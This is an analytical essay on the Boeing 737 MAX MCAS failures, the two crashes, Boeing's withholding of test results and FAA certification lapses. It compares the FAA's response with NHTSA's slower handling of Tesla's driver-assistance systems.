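The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different place. This made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift and stalls. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

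MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots pulled it back up. Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed.

The fullest account of what followed is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so its harshest judgements should be read with some caution. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

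On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly installed refurbished sensor. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within about six minutes, killing 157.

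Both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, so inexperience is a poor explanation. Maintenance may have contributed, at least in Indonesia. Investigators rejected photographs that a Lion Air mechanic supplied as proof of the sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the sensor. But sensors sometimes fail, and Boeing's design let a single failure cause the software to counteract the pilots.

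Boeing relied on pilots to recover from such a failure. FAA guidance assumes that they will respond within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the outcome as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it, and the rules at the time did not require Boeing to.

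A cockpit alert should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. On more than 80 per cent of MAXs it did not work, because the software linked it to an optional display that most airlines did not buy. Boeing noticed the fault in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft. A manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as if it worked.

### A promise about training

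Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive and takes crews off the schedule. Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

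MCAS threatened this plan because a new flight-control function might need new training. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In July 2014, while the FAA was still questioning Boeing's assumption, the company announced that pilots of the previous model "will not require a simulator course". The FAA did not provisionally agree until August 2016, when it approved computer-based training that took about two hours.

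In March 2016 Boeing's managers gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The company's chief technical pilot for the 737 also talked at least one airline out of simulator training. In March 2017 he wrote of a possible training requirement that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

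The sales message affected safety at both Boeing and Tesla. Boeing sold the 737 MAX as needing fewer hours of pilot training and played down its software, so pilots did not know it was there. Tesla promised less effort at the wheel and talked up its software, so some drivers expected too much of it. Pilots and drivers were then less prepared for the automation to fail.

The two companies are otherwise different. Tesla's manuals and screens tell drivers to supervise the car, whereas the MAX manual didn't explain MCAS to pilots. Boeing also needed the FAA's agreement to keep its promise, so it had a direct financial reason to limit what the agency understood. Tesla can sell cars and make its claims without NHTSA's approval.

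### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA delegates much of the work of checking a new airliner to the manufacturer's own employees, known at Boeing as authorized representatives, who judge on the agency's behalf whether designs meet its rules. This lets the agency draw on engineers who know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays their salaries and controls their careers.

In 2016, while Boeing was trying to get the MAX certified, it surveyed its employees who represented the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test and never told the FAA. Another asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative again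 raised the danger of false readings, but colleagues discounted the concern. Both concerns were raised more than two years before the first crash, and the representatives did not pass them on to the FAA. Not all of these failures broke FAA rules.

In 2019 the FAA commissioned an outside review from a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and foreign regulators, which produced the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel concluded that the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's certification proposals because it did not know enough about MCAS and had "limited involvement" in overseeing it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). MCAS was never evaluated as "a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents, according to Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly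 review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019). The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*.

The Transportation Department's inspector general was less harsh about motives. AVweb reported that the auditors found the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But FAA guidance did not properly cover adding new technology to an existing model, and the agency ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. This gap mattered because the MAX was the twelfth variation on a design the FAA first approved in 1967.

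House staff went further and called the FAA's failures the result of regulatory capture. Their best evidence is career officials' accounts of FAA managers siding with Boeing after the agency's technical staff had judged a design potentially unsafe and in breach of FAA rules. One of these cases concerned lightning protection on the 787, not the 737 MAX. On MCAS, the specialists seem to have known too little to raise an objection.

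In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 49 per cent of respondents doubted that the agency would address safety concerns. Forty-three per cent thought it delegated too much to industry, and 34 per cent said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues stayed silent. The FAA also exempted the MAX from a requirement for a modern crew-alerting system after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

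The evidence on the MAX comes much closer to demonstrating industry influence than anything on the public record about Tesla and NHTSA. That does not show that NHTSA is less influenced by industry, because Congress, foreign regulators and the inspector general all examined how the FAA handled the MAX, and nobody has obtained a comparable set of internal records on Autopilot.

### What the FAA did between the crashes

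On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings that could push the nose down. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from a draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that if MCAS were left as it was, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, saying it did not have the data to justify a grounding.

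The estimate of 15 crashes may have seemed less urgent at the time. If the fleet flew for 30 to 45 years, it would mean one crash every two or three years, and Boeing expected to have a fix much sooner. If crashes were spread evenly, the chance of another within 132 days, the time between the two accidents, would have been about 11 to 17 per cent. On the FAA's assumptions the chance must have been lower, because airlines had only a small part of the eventual fleet at the time. The timing of the second crash suggests that the analysts had underestimated the danger. But even by their estimate, the FAA was accepting a real chance of losing another full airliner to keep the MAX in normal service for a few months.

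It is also unclear whether senior officials considered the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told committee staff a year later that he was not familiar with its details. He could not recall talking to Boeing about the MAX between the crashes, although emails show that he arranged a call about Lion Air in January 2019.

After the Ethiopian crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and Canada on 13 March. The FAA grounded it later on the 13th, after identifying similarities between the Ethiopian and Lion Air flights, making the United States the last major aviation power to act. Waiting for evidence was defensible, and no MAX crashed during the delay. The decision that mattered was to let the aircraft keep flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash.

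### Reform, a lost panel and a dropped prosecution

The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. The FAA set up an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned software, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the controls without a command from the crew. It also gives the agency more say over which company employees can act on its behalf. If the disclosure rule had existed in 2012, Boeing would have found it much harder to keep the simulator result to itself.

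The law did not settle doubts about delegation. In February 2021, two months after it passed, the inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* said it was not clear whether the FAA could spot future high-risk problems among Boeing's delegated staff. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was also still struggling with limited engineering resources.

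On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The panel had left Boeing's factory without the bolts that should have held it in place, a fault unrelated to MCAS. The accident still revived the older complaint that Boeing put production ahead of safety. The FAA responded much faster this time, grounding the MAX 9s with the same panel the next day.

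The FAA has since returned some of the work it had taken away from Boeing. After an eight-month review, it again let the company issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). Issuing these certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is fit to fly, is a narrower job than approving a design. In October 2026 the FAA certified the largest model, the MAX 10, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it (Associated Press, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). The approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). Congress set these requirements in 2022 in return for letting the MAX 10 keep its older alerting system. They include a further check on angle-of-attack readings.

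The criminal case ended without a trial. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed the same day to defer prosecution, and Boeing accepted responsibility, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). In May 2024, four months after the panel blew out, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud programme. Boeing then offered to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

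In May 2025 the department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement, which cost Boeing $1.1 billion, and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. He did so in November 2025. He called the victims' families' objections compelling but said that case law did not let him refuse merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself. It later refused a rehearing (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). No appeal to the Supreme Court appears to have been reported by early December.

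Shareholders have also struggled in court. In July 2026 an appeals court decertified a class action that accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety before the panel accident (Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026)). Three months later the Ninth Circuit decertified a class action by Tesla buyers.

### Grounding an aircraft and recalling a car

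The FAA's record on the MAX is a byword for regulatory failure, yet it acted far faster than NHTSA has on driver assistance.

| Starting point | Regulatory step | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash, October 2018 | FAA emergency directive | 9 |
| Lion Air crash, October 2018 | FAA grounds the MAX | 135 |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash, March 2019 | FAA grounds the MAX | 3 |
| MAX 9 panel accident, January 2024 | FAA grounds affected MAX 9s | 1 |
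| NHTSA opens main Autopilot case, August 2021 | Tesla files recall | 851 |
| Tesla reports fatal FSD crash in poor visibility, June 2024 | No recall by 5 December 2026 | 891 so far |

House staff accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety for 135 days. NHTSA spent longer than that on the first stage of each of its main cases against Autopilot, BlueCruise and FSD. The comparison makes the FAA look somewhat better than it should, because an airliner crash kills far more people at once and a regulator can hardly delay its response. But much of the difference in speed comes from the law.

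An airliner needs the FAA's approval to fly, and the FAA can withdraw it by an emergency order that takes effect at once. After the MAX was grounded, Boeing had to satisfy the FAA that the plane was safe before airlines could use it again, which took 20 months. NHTSA doesn't approve cars, because car makers certify their own vehicles. It has to build a defect case, and Autopilot stayed in use while its safety was uncertain.

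Requiring approval before sale would not clearly solve the problem. The FAA examined the MAX before airlines bought it and still missed the central flaw, because it did not understand the software and trusted Boeing to explain it. NHTSA has too few software engineers available for such reviews, and Tesla changes FSD every few weeks. If NHTSA had to approve each version, it might end up delegating the work to Tesla's employees, who would have the same conflict of interest as Boeing's representatives.

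A power to suspend a feature would be easier to borrow from aviation. A grounded airliner earns nothing, and owners of a grounded car could not get to work, but a company can switch off automatic steering by download and leave the rest of the car as it was. For example, a temporary suspension of FSD in fog would disrupt owners much less than the MAX grounding disrupted airlines. Congress would have to create the power and include some safeguard against NHTSA using it too hastily, since nobody has established how many crashes driver assistance prevents.

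### Pilots, drivers and the person who must step in

The pilots in the MAX crashes were paying attention and had thousands of hours on 737s between them, but they had little or no means of understanding the system they were struggling with. In many of the Autopilot crashes NHTSA investigated, the driver was not looking at the road, which gives Tesla a defence that Boeing lacked.

However, drivers get none of the preparation that pilots do. Nobody tests them on the system before they use it, and there is no second person at the controls. If a professional test pilot needed more than ten seconds to diagnose a fault in a simulator, it is optimistic to expect a commuter to do so in two or three. Unlike a pilot, a driver can often avoid a crash by braking, but only if they notice the danger in time.

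The strongest lesson from the MAX is about relying on people to keep a system safe. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and kept that assumption despite evidence that they might not. Companies that sell Level 2 systems also rely on drivers to catch the software's mistakes. A regulator should ask for realistic tests of how quickly ordinary users respond, including users who have grown bored, before it accepts that a warning is adequate. NHTSA has requested this kind of data from Tesla for poor-visibility conditions, but only after nine crashes.

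### Two crashes against many

The MAX crashes were easy to connect. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service, and two had crashed minutes after take-off with the same fault. Aviation authorities investigate every such accident in detail, and the flight recorders showed how the aircraft had moved.

Driver-assistance crashes are spread over several years and millions of cars, and the road, weather and driver differ each time. The fatal ones are a tiny share of road deaths, so a pattern can persist unnoticed. Heavy use of Autopilot might also be the only reason for a cluster of Tesla crashes, but heavy use couldn't explain the two MAX crashes.

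The FAA could estimate 15 future crashes because it had a reasonable idea of how much the fleet would fly. NHTSA could not make a similar estimate for each driver-assistance system because it has declined to make companies report mileage regularly. But an estimate may not be enough to make a regulator act, since the FAA had one in December 2018 and left the aircraft in service.

### Who holds the information

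NHTSA has no certification work to delegate, so it has no equivalent of Boeing's authorized representatives. That removes one conflict of interest but leaves the agency more dependent on the company. Boeing's representatives had a formal duty to the FAA, even if several failed in it, whereas Tesla's engineers work only for Tesla. To get information from the company, NHTSA usually has to know what to ask for.

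Both agencies have been short of expertise. The FAA assigned too few specialists to the MAX to understand what Boeing was telling it, and NHTSA has shrunk since 2025. But more staff would not have revealed the ten-second test, because the FAA did not know to ask for it. Congress addressed that problem in 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about new aircraft without being asked. A similar rule for Level 2 systems would require carmakers to submit their tests of driver reaction times when a system goes on sale, rather than when an investigator requests them.
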